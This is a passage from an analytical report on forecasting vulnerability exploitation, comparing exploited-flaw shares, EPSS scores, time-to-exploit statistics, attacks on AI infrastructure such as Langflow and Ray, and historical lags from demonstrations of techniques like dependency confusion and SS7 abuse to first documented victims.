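The true figure could be above 4% for two other reasons. First, much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. If half of the 10,480 flaws had only code that doesn't work, the upper limit for the rest would be 8%. Second, the count of exploited flaws stops at the end of 2025, when a flaw published that December had been public for a few weeks at most. So 4% is an upper limit on the share known to be exploited by then, and attackers may eventually exploit more.

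The same division gives very different results with Suciu and colleagues' records, which cover 1999 to early 2020, and with the four collections of public exploit code that Mosk used.

| Records | Flaws with exploit code | Known exploited flaws | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, any tracked exploit | 10,480 | about 422 | 4% |
| Suciu and colleagues, functional exploits | 32,093 | 4,084 | 13% |
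| Suciu and colleagues, proofs of concept | 21,849 | 4,084 | 19% |
| Mosk, four collections | about 4,700 | 1,624 | 35% |

Most of the spread comes from the second column. VulnCheck's count probably covers a fifth of the year's CVEs, while Mosk found code for only 4.5% of the CVEs he studied, close to the 4% that Householder and colleagues reported for earlier years. One of Mosk's collections is an index kept by VulnCheck, so the firm presumably counts more kinds of exploit than that index contains. Of the proofs of concept that Suciu and colleagues collected, 58% are written descriptions of how to trigger the flaw rather than code. Their functional exploits can outnumber proofs of concept because they come mostly from ratings by IBM and the security firm Tenable, which label a flaw as having a working exploit without necessarily publishing one.

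The 35% and the 19% are upper bounds that may be far too high, since many exploited flaws may have no code in those collections. The 13% is closer to a real share, because Suciu and colleagues treated an attack in the wild as proof that a functional exploit existed. A sensible starting estimate for the chance of exploitation is therefore about 3% or 4% for a flaw with any posted exploit, and nearer 10% for a flaw with an exploit that independent people have confirmed to work. The second estimate rests on older data and is much less certain.

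### A probability for each flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores each CVE individually, whereas a reference class gives every flaw in it the same probability. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores every day. Each score is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, the wording of its description, its severity metrics, online mentions and public exploit code. FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can test the scores only against later events.

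Scores can change quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw published on 19 December 2025 that scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA listed it in March 2026.

The current version, the fifth, came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports a score of 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data, a random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The developer ran this test itself, and the test measures only ranking. A forecaster also needs to know whether attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws that score 0.1. Empirical Security reports that it improved this property, called calibration, but gives no figure.

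Martinuz and Ceravolo independently tested the fourth version of EPSS. They took 38,368 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 that CISA had not listed within 30 days, ranked them by their EPSS score on day 30, and checked which ones CISA listed in the following 180 days. CISA listed 40 of them, or 0.10%. The top 5% of the EPSS ranking contained 16 of those 40. The top 5% by CVSS, the standard severity score, contained 5. Many CVEs tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10, but breaking the ties differently could have raised that count to 9 at most. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 later listings and CVSS caught 4, too few to show which predicts better.

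Even among the 1,919 flaws that EPSS ranked highest in 2025, CISA later listed only 0.8%. The rate is so low partly because the test excludes flaws that CISA listed within 30 days of publication. There were 92 of these, and with them included, CISA listed 132 of 38,460 flaws, or 0.34%, within seven months. CISA's catalogue also omits many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck recorded attacks on its own bait machines through 61 of the 495 flaws it added in early 2026, and Garrity found only 12 of those 61 in CISA's catalogue.

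EPSS uses a much broader definition of exploitation than the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues that Mosk combined. Those catalogues contain 5,718 exploited flaws in total and cover 1.4% of all published CVEs. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month. Empirical Security says its separate commercial model is trained on more than 19,000 exploited CVEs, which would be about 6% of the 318,000 that EPSS scored in June 2026. The broader count relies on observed activity, not confirmed reports, so an EPSS score will tend to be too high for a question that requires a confirmed compromise.

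### Whether attackers have limited capacity

Mosk suggests a reason why more disclosures did not bring more exploitation. Attackers have limited time and skill, and they spend both on the flaws with the highest expected return, much as the economist Gary Becker described criminals weighing gains against costs. If that is right, the number of flaws exploited stays about the same as more are published, and the share exploited falls.

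Mosk's data on exploit code fit this account. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Researchers wrote more demonstrations, but attackers did not use more of them. The extra flaws did not look unattractive to attackers, since their average EPSS scores were about the same as before. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited in the first month also fits, because it stayed near 200. Had the share stayed constant, a 45% rise in CVEs would have taken the count from 194 in 2025 to about 280. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

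The statistical support from Glasswing is weaker than it first appears. Disclosures grew by two thirds, so the number of exploited flaws should have grown by the same proportion if attackers exploited a constant share. Mosk's 95% interval for the change in the three-month count runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 40%, which just excludes a two-thirds rise. His interval for the one-month count extends past a doubling, so it does not exclude one. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the comparison includes so few firms.

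The count could also be steady because the organisations that report exploitation can investigate only so many cases. Someone has to notice an attack, trace it to a particular flaw and publish the finding. Garrity lists 79 organisations that were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in early 2026, and the top six accounted for more than half of the 495. If their staff are at capacity, the catalogues will grow slowly however many flaws attackers use. Late reports would also hold the count down for a while, as the Chinese products show.

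The 12,000 flaws attacked every month also show that capacity can't be a fixed number of flaws. Once somebody has automated an attack, adding it to a scanner takes little effort. The limit is more likely the work of turning a newly published flaw into a reliable attack, and the argument is most plausible for that step.

When disclosures surge, recent counts of exploited flaws are a safer guide for forecasters than recent shares. VulnCheck's additions grew by 10% in a half-year when CVEs grew by 45%, so multiplying the new CVEs by the old ratio would have predicted about 650 additions instead of the actual 495. The surge also lowers the probability that a typical new flaw will be exploited. Both adjustments assume that attackers' capacity stays the same. Attackers had no access to Claude Mythos Preview in the months that Mosk studied, and a comparable model would make the work that limits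 their capacity easier.

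## How soon exploited flaws are exploited, in ordinary software and in AI products

For flaws that attackers do exploit, published estimates of how soon exploitation begins differ by months. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average about a week before the patch. VulnCheck's median for the same year is 120 days after the flaw's publication. Both can be right, because the firms measure from different events, count different flaws and use different kinds of average.

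### Four measures of speed

*Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (Pernet) lists Mandiant's averages up to 2023, and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds those for 2024 and 2025. Garrity reports VulnCheck's figures. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) measures the time until CISA lists a flaw.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
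|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch released | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws disclosed in the period, including zero-days | 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020–21), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE published | First evidence of exploitation | Flaws of any age whose first evidence appeared in the period | 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
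| VulnCheck, share exploited by publication day | CVE published | First evidence of exploitation | The same flaws | 28.9% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, median | CVE published | CISA listing | Flaws that CISA listed, probably only new and severe ones | 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025) |

One set of events can produce all four results. In an invented example, attackers exploit seven flaws for the first time in the same year. For simplicity, each vendor releases its patch on the day of publication.

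| Flaw | Days from publication to first exploitation | Days from publication to CISA listing |
|---|---|---|
| A | −150 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 120 | Not listed |
| E | 400 | Not listed |
| F | 900 | Not listed |
| G | 1,500 | Not listed |

Mandiant's method includes only flaws disclosed in the period, here A to D. The mean time to exploitation for those four is (−150 + 0 + 2 + 120) ÷ 4, or −7 days. VulnCheck's method includes all seven flaws, so the median is D's 120 days, and two of the seven, or 29%, were exploited on or before the day they were published. CISA listed only A, B and C, and the median wait for a listing is 5 days. The mean time to exploitation for all seven flaws, which none of the firms reports, is 396 days.

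The old flaws E, F and G account for most of the disagreement. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, three in ten exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Rapid7's other figures cover only newly disclosed flaws with severity scores from 7 to 10. Attackers exploited 146 of these in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. If Rapid7's median covers much the same flaws, it leaves out those first exploited long after disclosure. That would explain why it is shorter than VulnCheck's median even though CISA usually lists a flaw after the first attack. CIRCL's median of 298 days is longer than either, mainly because it includes old flaws and usually counts the days until a catalogue listing.

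Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) cites the Zero Day Clock project for a fall in the median time to exploitation from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Mandiant's mean for 2018–19 was only 63 days, so the two series can't be measuring the same thing. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, some of the fall occurs because recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. When Sysdig wrote in March 2026, most flaws from 2024 had been public for less than 771 days, so the slowest cases were still missing from the data.

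Some articles also mix figures from different series. AlgeriaTech, a news site, gives a mean time to exploit of 44 days by 2025 and, in the next paragraph, Mandiant's mean of −7 days for the same year.

### How Mandiant counts zero-days

*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google forum, explains that Mandiant uses the patch date, not the disclosure date, to separate zero-days from n-days, and excludes products that their vendors no longer support. An average time-to-exploit that includes both kinds can be negative only if zero-days count as negative numbers.

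The best evidence on earlier years comes from Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*, which covers Mandiant's study of 246 exploited flaws from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 153 (62%) were zero-days. Seven had no patch, so Mandiant counted their time only up to the end of the year. Mandiant reported that without that cap, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32.

The effect of the cap suggests that Mandiant was probably already counting zero-days as negative times in 2021–22. A difference of 12 days across 246 flaws is about 2,950 days, or 420 for each unpatched flaw. Counting days until Mandiant published the study in September 2023 would have added about nine months for a flaw from the end of 2022 and 21 months for one from the end of 2021, so an average of 420 days fits a mixture of the two. The extra time could lower the mean only if days without a patch counted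 as negative.

The method therefore looks broadly consistent from 2021 onwards. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the 2023 average as covering exploitation before or after the patch, and the averages for 2024 and 2025 could only be negative if they included zero-days. The details may still have changed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, calls the −7 days an estimate and doesn't explain how Mandiant handled missing patches or extreme values. Missing patches should matter less in 2025, since Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that all 90 zero-days it counted that year have been patched. The treatment of zero-days in the 63-day average for 2018–19 is less certain.

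Even if the method of calculation stays the same, the average time to exploit can fall without attackers getting faster. Suppose they always exploit n-days 40 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it. If 62% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the average is 2.8 days after the patch. If 70% are, it is 2 days before the patch. In Mandiant's data, the zero-day share rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023.

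Slower patching also lowers the average, even if attackers behave no differently. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 May, it counts as −10 days if the vendor releases a patch on 11 May, but −60 if the patch comes on 30 June. Better detection also lowers the average when investigators find earlier traces of an attack. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* suggests that the high zero-day share of 2023 may partly reflect better detection, and notes that many first-exploitation dates are unpublished or given only as a month or quarter.

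A falling average doesn't show that defenders have less time after a patch. Mandiant's average fell from 44 days in its 2020–21 study to 32 days in its 2021–22 study, but its researchers thought n-day exploitation might have become slightly slower.

### After the patch

Forecasters usually ask about flaws that have a patch and no known attacks. For these flaws, the record of n-days is more useful than Mandiant's overall mean, because the lag from patch to first attack can't be negative.

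Mandiant counted 41 n-days among the exploited flaws disclosed in 2023.

| Time since the patch | N-days exploited by then | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 12% |
| 1 week | 12 | 29% |
| 1 month | 23 | 56% |
| 6 months | 39 | 95% |

The counts for one day and one week are calculated from the percentages in CPO Magazine. Pernet gives 5% for the first day, which is probably the number of flaws mistaken for a percentage. The median is between a week and a month, well above −7 days.

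N-day exploitation probably sped up between 2021–22 and 2023. Attackers exploited 29 of 93 n-days (31%) within a month in the earlier period, and 23 of 41 (56%) in 2023. But exploitation took more than six months for 23 of the 93 and only two of the 41, and some slow cases from 2023 may not have surfaced when Mandiant did its count. Excluding cases that took more than six months makes the comparison fairer, and the share exploited within a month still rose from 29 of 70 (41%) to 23 of 39 (59%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a real change is moderate.

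These figures give F(t) in the formula P(t) = s × F(t), where s is the share of flaws exploited. For flaws with public exploit code, the previous section put s at about 3% or 4%. If s is 4% and F(t) is 56% at one month, the chance of exploitation within a month of the patch is 2.2%. This estimate is rough because Mandiant's sample probably contains more serious cases than VulnCheck's catalogue, and serious flaws may attract attackers sooner. The chance of documented harm is lower than the chance of exploitation.

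### What the 28% figure covers

VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) found that 28.3% of 159 exploited flaws had been exploited within a day of disclosure. The figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so the claim that attackers exploit 28% of all flaws within a day is a misreading.

The Hacker News' *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* (2025) reports that attackers exploited 45 of the 159 flaws within a day, another 14 within a month and another 45 within a year. The other 55, or 35%, took more than a year. These slow cases outnumbered those exploited within a day but received much less attention.

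One of VulnCheck's own press releases includes the quotation "28% of CVEs are exploited within the first 24 hours of disclosure". CyberScoop's *VulnCheck spotted 159 actively exploited vulnerabilities in first few months of 2025* (2025) opens by reporting that attackers exploited nearly a third of vulnerabilities within a day, and only then mentions that all 159 vulnerabilities had been exploited.

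The claim can't be true of all flaws. About 35,000 CVEs were published in the first half of 2026, and 28% of them would be 9,800. VulnCheck added only 495 flaws to its catalogue in that period, and the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues together contain fewer than 6,000 from all years. Of the 495, 116 (23.4%) had evidence of exploitation by publication day, equal to about 0.3% of the CVEs published in that half-year, or one in 300.

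Mandiant's study of 2023 also contains a 28% figure, but it measures the share of flaws exploited rather than the speed of exploitation. Help Net Security reports that 72% of the flaws with a public exploit were not known to have been exploited, which leaves 28% that were. This is far above the 3% or 4% estimated from VulnCheck's records, probably because Mandiant started from a smaller and more serious set of flaws. Mandiant had only 138 exploited flaws for the year, so it can't have counted more than about 490 with a public exploit, whereas VulnCheck counted more than 10,000 for 2025.

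The share of VulnCheck's known exploited flaws that had been exploited by publication day was 23.6% in its original report on 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Some of this variation comes from record-keeping. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025) notes that evidence found later raised the 2024 figure. It also reports that VulnCheck obtained CVE numbers for at least 32 flaws already known to have been exploited. Such flaws always count as exploited by publication day, because they were published only after someone noticed the attacks. Without 32 of them, the 2025 figure would be about 26%.

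Garrity (2026) concludes in *State of Exploitation 2026* that the timing of exploitation was highly consistent between 2024 and 2025. He also warns that exploitation on the day a CVE is published isn't always zero-day exploitation, because attackers may have started a few hours after publication, or the vendor may have released a patch days earlier.

In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the share of exploited flaws that were exploited by publication day fell, but the median time from publication to first exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Exploitation in the weeks after publication became more common. About 27% of exploited flaws were first exploited in the 80 days after publication day, whereas in 2025 about 21% were first exploited in the 120 days after it.

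Garrity interprets the lower median as faster exploitation, though the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed near 200. A surge in new CVEs could also have lowered the median, because more new flaws make the exploited ones younger on average even if attackers work at the same pace.

### Means, medians and hidden attacks

Waiting times are usually skewed, with many short waits and a few very long ones. In Householder and colleagues' study of public exploit code, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days.

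Half the exploits appeared within two days, but the mean was 91 days, so the slower half must have taken about 180 days on average. A forecaster who used only the median would miss these long waits, and one who took the mean as typical would expect to wait three months for code that appears within two days half the time. A table of the share published by each date would be more useful than either figure.

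The mean of a series with negative values can mislead in the other direction. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, although most of the attacks came after the patch. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) reports Mandiant's figure of −7 days as a median, but Kutscher gives it as a mean. A median of −7 would mean that attackers exploited at least half of the flaws a week or more before the patch. Most of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days, so the median may well have been negative in 2025 too, but the mean alone doesn't establish that.

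Attacks on a flaw can continue for months before it is disclosed. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of them not previously identified as zero-days, and the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. In a sample of 138 flaws, the size of Mandiant's for 2023, changing one flaw's lag from zero to −312 days would lower the mean by more than two days. Three such changes would lower it by almost seven, more than the drop between 2024 and 2025.

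Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. The date of the first attack is therefore a poor guide to when most victims are hit, and a data series based on first exploitation omits all later attacks. In a recent example reported by Help Net Security, Mandiant identified at least two groups that used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the July 2025 patches, and three more that used it afterwards.

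### From a public exploit to an attack

None of the four main measures starts at a demonstration. Two of Mandiant's cases from 2023 show how much that matters.

According to Pernet, CVE-2023-28121, a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin, became public on 23 March 2023, but nobody published technical details for more than three months. Researchers then showed how to exploit it, and a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits, appeared a day later. Another weaponised exploit followed within days. Attacks began one day after its author released a revised version, and two days later they peaked at 1.3 million in a day.

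CVE-2023-27997 was a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS, which runs firewalls and remote-access devices. It became public on 11 June 2023, and the press covered it immediately. Two blog posts with proofs of concept appeared on the second day. The first known attack came about four months after disclosure.

The lags in the two cases look similar when measured from disclosure, at a little over three months and about four months. The first drops to roughly a week if measured from the first public demonstration, while the second is still about four months.

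Mandiant attributes the difference mainly to the effort each attack required. The WordPress flaw was simple to exploit, so attackers could automate the attack. The Fortinet flaw was much harder to exploit reliably, and attackers also had to get past the devices' protections, but it was still worth the effort for skilled attackers who wanted access to large organisations. Across the 2023 sample, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the date of a public exploit and the date of the first attack.

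A demonstration is therefore most useful to a forecaster when it removes the main obstacle to exploitation. The lag could be a few days if someone with little skill can run the published exploit against many systems at once, or months if the exploit still needs expert work for each target. Two cases are too few to estimate how large the adjustment should be, but they show that the publication date alone is not enough to predict the lag.

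### Langflow: hours to the first attempt

Software for building and running AI systems has the same kinds of flaws as other server software. Attackers can exploit these flaws without involving the AI model. An attacker who can run commands on the server gains access to whatever that server can reach.

The best-timed case is CVE-2026-33017 in Langflow, which attackers exploited from the text of the advisory. Sysdig recorded the following sequence.

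| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory published | 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 0 |
| First attempt on a decoy | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes |
| Sustained scanning of several decoys begins | 18 March, 16:39 | 20 hours 34 minutes |
| An attacker takes configuration data from a decoy | 18 March, 20:55 | 24 hours 50 minutes |

The attack at 20 hours was an attempt on one of Sysdig's own decoys, though Sysdig's subtitle describes this as attackers compromising Langflow in 20 hours. An attacker took data almost five hours later, again from a decoy.

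The first attempt anywhere may also have come sooner than twenty hours. Sysdig set up its decoys some hours after the advisory appeared and could detect only attacks that reached them, so it would have missed any earlier attack on a real Langflow server. The observations don't establish that there was a real victim, so they can't provide even an upper limit on the time to the first victim.

For the Langflow flaws that CISA listed in May 2025 and August 2026, the record gives only upper limits on the time to exploitation. A single precisely timed case is not enough to estimate the expected time for Langflow, let alone for AI products in general.

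Garrity also reports attacks through two other Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Attackers used them to gain access, collect credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines. He discusses these attacks together with those on VulnCheck's decoys, so they probably don't represent separate victims. CISA had listed neither flaw when he wrote, so a question that depended on its catalogue would have resolved as no despite detailed evidence of exploitation.

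### Real victims in AI infrastructure

The attacks on Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI computing work over many machines, are better evidence of harm. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that for about seven months attackers had been breaking into Ray systems exposed to the internet, using them to mine cryptocurrency and gaining access to stored credentials. The owners lost computing power, which is a harm even if nobody stole their data.

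If exploitation began seven months before the report, it began around September 2023. The CVE record for the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, appeared only in November, so the lag from publication is probably negative. The lag from the patch could not be measured at the time, because Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw and had not issued a fix. It expected users to keep Ray on a protected network. A dataset that requires a patch date would have to invent one for this case or leave out one of the clearest examples of harm through AI infrastructure.

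Attacks can also go unreported for months. Someone who checked for public evidence in December 2023 could have concluded that Ray had a published flaw and no victims, although attacks had probably been under way for about three months. In the Langflow case, Sysdig published its findings within two days of the advisory because it was watching its own decoy machines. Decoys reveal attempts quickly, but finding a real victim depends on someone investigating a system that wasn't set up to be watched.

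### Whether AI products differ from other servers

Of the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products. These products included tools for building models and workflows, managing workloads and running AI agents. Garrity gives no median lag for the 28 flaws, so there is no direct comparison with how quickly flaws in other software were exploited.

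VulnCheck recorded attacks on its own decoy machines through 10 of the 28 AI-product flaws (36%), compared with 51 of the other 467 flaws (11%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Attackers may scan the internet for AI products more indiscriminately than for most software. VulnCheck may also have set up more decoys for AI products because it was interested in them, in which case the gap would be weak evidence about attackers' behavior. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of decoys for each product.

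The reasons to expect fast attacks on AI products apply to other servers too. Sysdig points out that an attacker could exploit the Langflow flaw with a single request and no password. Rapid7 finds familiar weaknesses in AI platforms, including poor authentication and unsafe handling of incoming data. An internet-facing content management system or file-sharing server with the same weaknesses would also be an easy target for automated attacks.

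AI servers may be more rewarding to attackers who get in, because they often hold keys to paid AI services, cloud accounts and company databases. Sysdig adds that data science teams run many of these servers and may not patch as regularly as the teams that run a company's main systems. That is plausible, but Sysdig offers no patching data to support it. It also treats Langflow's more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a sign that many servers are exposed, but people can star a project to show interest without installing it.

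It is difficult to compare how quickly flaws are exploited in different types of product, even with more data. In VulnCheck's figures for 2025, flaws in operating systems were exploited fastest. Garrity thinks this is because Microsoft, Apple and others often disclose a flaw and its exploitation in the same advisory. In the first half of 2026, security tools, developer tools, device-management platforms and desktop applications were among the faster categories, which he attributes to their wide use and the access they provide. If makers of AI products start to report exploitation as promptly as Microsoft does, the measured lag for AI products will fall even if the attacks don't change.

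For now, the best reference class for an ordinary flaw in an AI product is flaws in internet-facing server software that require similar access and are about as easy to exploit. The AI label alone doesn't justify expecting faster exploitation. A forecaster can allow for an attempt within a day when the flaw is easy to exploit and many servers are exposed, but needs to allow more time for documented harm, because a real loss may stay hidden for months, while an attempt on a decoy may be public within days.

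## New attack techniques before AI: how long until the first victims

The lags in the previous section are for single flaws. Older techniques are a better guide to when a new technique, such as prompt injection, will produce its first victim. Researchers demonstrated the ten techniques below between 1996 and 2021 against websites, phones, cars and other ordinary technology. Five have documented victims, and the other five have no publicly known victims. None of the ten has a documented victim in the year after its demonstration.

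Each interval runs from the first public demonstration that the attack works on a real product or network to the first documented loss. SS7, the signalling system telephone companies use to exchange instructions, has two rows because researchers demonstrated two attacks on it, locating phones and intercepting messages, six years apart.

| Technique | First public demonstration | First documented harm and its source | Lag |
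|---|---|---|---|
| Package-name confusion: publishing a software package under the name of somebody's private one | 9 February 2021 | 25–30 December 2022; the affected project's notice | 684 days at most |
| SS7: intercepting text messages | December 2014 | Mid-January 2017; the phone company's confirmation | About 25 months |
| Forged certificates made with collisions in MD5, an old cryptographic function | 30 December 2008 | Between February 2010 and May 2012; analysis of the Flame malware | 14 to 41 months |
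| SQL injection: slipping database commands into a website's input | 25 December 1998 | February 2002; a US government complaint | 38 months at most |
| SS7: locating phones | 27 December 2008 | April 2014; Ukraine's telecoms regulator | About 64 months at most |
| Extortion with public-key encryption | May 1996 | 2006; antivirus firms' reports | About 10 years |
| Wireless attack on implanted heart devices | March 2008 | None known by the end of 2024 | More than 16 years |
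| Remote control of cars | August 2011 | None known by the end of 2024 | More than 13 years |
| Malicious USB firmware: reprogramming an ordinary USB stick to attack the computer | August 2014 | None known by the end of 2024 | More than 10 years |
| Rowhammer: corrupting computer memory by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly | March 2015 | None known by the end of 2024 | Almost 10 years |
| Spectre and Meltdown: reading secrets through design faults in processors | January 2018 | None known by the end of 2024 | Almost 7 years |

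These lags are much longer than is typical for single flaws, partly because they measure the time to a documented loss rather than to the first attack.

"None known" means only that no confirmed report of a victim was public by the end of 2024, so a forecaster should check for reports from 2025 and 2026 before using those rows. Most official statements are older than that cutoff. When Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in July 2015 after a demonstration on a Jeep, it said it knew of no injuries from such an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in January 2018, when Spectre and Meltdown had only just become public, that it had no evidence of malicious use of the flaws. The five rows give minimum lags, so they belong in the set as censored cases.

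### Package-name confusion: hundreds of copies, few known victims

Programmers build software from ready-made components called packages, many of which they download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Companies also write private packages for their own use. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name as a private one, the company's tools may install the stranger's version by mistake.

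The researcher Alex Birsan described this technique on 9 February 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *Security researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft and others by exploiting open-source repositories*, 2021). According to Sonatype (2021), which sells protection against malicious packages, he had got test code into the systems of more than 35 technology companies and earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

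Within 48 hours, other people had published more than 275 imitations on npm, and by early March the count had passed 700. Most collected only a computer's name and address, enough to support a claim for a bounty. But Sonatype's *Newly Identified Dependency Confusion Packages Target Amazon, Zillow, and Slack* describes some that tried to copy password files or records of typed commands. Some of these opened a remote connection to the victim's machine. Sonatype found these packages around 2 March, three weeks after Birsan's publication, and had not seen any of its customers run them. They count as malicious content seen outside research, the first rung on the ladder of evidence.

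The earliest well-dated victims were users of PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed its daily test version on Linux also received a malicious package from PyPI with the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. PyTorch found that the package sent login keys and other private files to an outside server. The project learned of the package on 30 December and published a warning the next day, within a week of the first possible theft.

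Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads. The number of victims was probably smaller, because the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the component, and PyTorch does not load it by default. Nobody has published a count of the machines that lost data, so a strict resolver could reject the case. According to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, the uploader claimed to be a researcher who had not meant to steal secrets. The users had not agreed to the experiment, so the uploader's motive does not change the classification.

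The 684-day gap is an upper limit, because an earlier victim may have stayed silent or not known the cause. Imitations appeared within two days of the demonstration and hostile ones within three weeks, but the first well-documented losses came after 22 months. A forecaster who treated the 700 packages as 700 attacks would have expected victims much sooner.

### SS7: years of spying before the first known theft

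SS7 dates from the 1970s, and its designers assumed every request came from a genuine telephone company. For example, one company may ask another where a customer's phone is to route a call. Wired's *Fixing the Cell Network Flaw That Lets Hackers Drain Bank Accounts* (2017) explains that an impostor with access to the network gets the same answer as a real company.

In *Locating Mobile Phones using SS7*, a talk on 27 December 2008 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin, Engel showed how to track a phone to the nearest city. The first documented victims came more than five years later, in April 2014. Enea's *Taking up the Gauntlet* (2014) describes an investigation by Ukraine's telecoms regulator into messages from Russian network addresses that changed the settings of some MTS Ukraine customers over three days that month. The messages exposed the customers' locations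 and redirected outgoing calls to a landline in St Petersburg.

The regulator reported its findings in May 2014, but hardly any news outlets outside Ukraine and Russia covered them. The telecom security company Enea wrote about them that December. The account comes from one side of a conflict, and MTS Russia denied controlling the address.

Enea AdaptiveMobile Security's *The Hidden Global Battlefield* (2022) calls the Ukrainian reports of SS7 attacks the world's first, but earlier attacks may have gone unreported. The announcement of a follow-up talk, Chaos Communication Congress's *SS7* (2014), mentions companies that were already selling phone tracking accurate to 50 metres. Their customers may well have tracked people without consent before April 2014, so the 64-month lag is another upper limit.

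The follow-up talk took place on 27 December 2014, the same month that several researchers publicised ways to intercept calls and text messages. The attack on calls in Ukraine came about eight months earlier. If nobody had publicly demonstrated call interception before that attack, the lag for call interception is negative.

Attacks on text messages followed the usual order. In mid-January 2017, criminals in Germany used SS7 to redirect the one-time codes that banks text to customers. They already had the customers' usernames, passwords and phone numbers, so with the codes they could empty the accounts. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed the attack, but IBTimes UK's *SS7 hack* reports that the banks affected and the sums stolen remained unknown. Paganini (2017), in *Hackers are stealing money from Bank accounts in Germany*, covered the operator's confirmation on 4 May, three and a half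 months after the thefts.

The lag for SS7 depends on which disclosure we count from. The first financial loss came 25 months after the demonstrations of message interception, but eight years after Engel's talk. In late 2024, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, began to investigate coordinated location tracking through mobile signalling networks. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) attributes such surveillance to structural weaknesses that persist.

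### Implanted heart devices: no known victim

In March 2008 a team that included Daniel Halperin, Tadayoshi Kohno and Kevin Fu announced that it had taken wireless control of an implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects a dangerous heart rhythm with an electric shock. The team placed its antenna a few centimetres from a device that was not in a patient, then read patient data, changed the treatment settings and triggered a shock. In 2012 the security researcher Barnaby Jack demonstrated a similar attack that he said worked from about 15 metres.

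In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, and in March 2019 it warned of weaknesses in the radio link of many Medtronic defibrillators. Both times it said that it knew of no patient harmed through the flaws. The lag is therefore at least 11 years, even if we ignore the absence of reports since 2019.

An attacker would gain no money and hardly any useful data from this technique, and would have to find someone with a vulnerable device and get within radio range of it. Someone who wants to injure a particular person has simpler ways to do it. In the best-known attempt to profit from flaws in heart devices, which involved no attack on patients, the investment firm Muddy Waters bet against the shares of the manufacturer St. Jude Medical in August 2016 and then published claims about its products' security.

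But a murder by this method could pass for a device fault or a natural death, and a doctor would rarely have reason to suspect an attack. So the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attack has happened when the target is a heart device than when the attack empties bank accounts. A single attack might have gone unnoticed, though a long series would probably have been discovered.

### Flame, SQL injection and ransomware

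The remaining three techniques with victims have lags that depend heavily on how the forecaster reads the dates.

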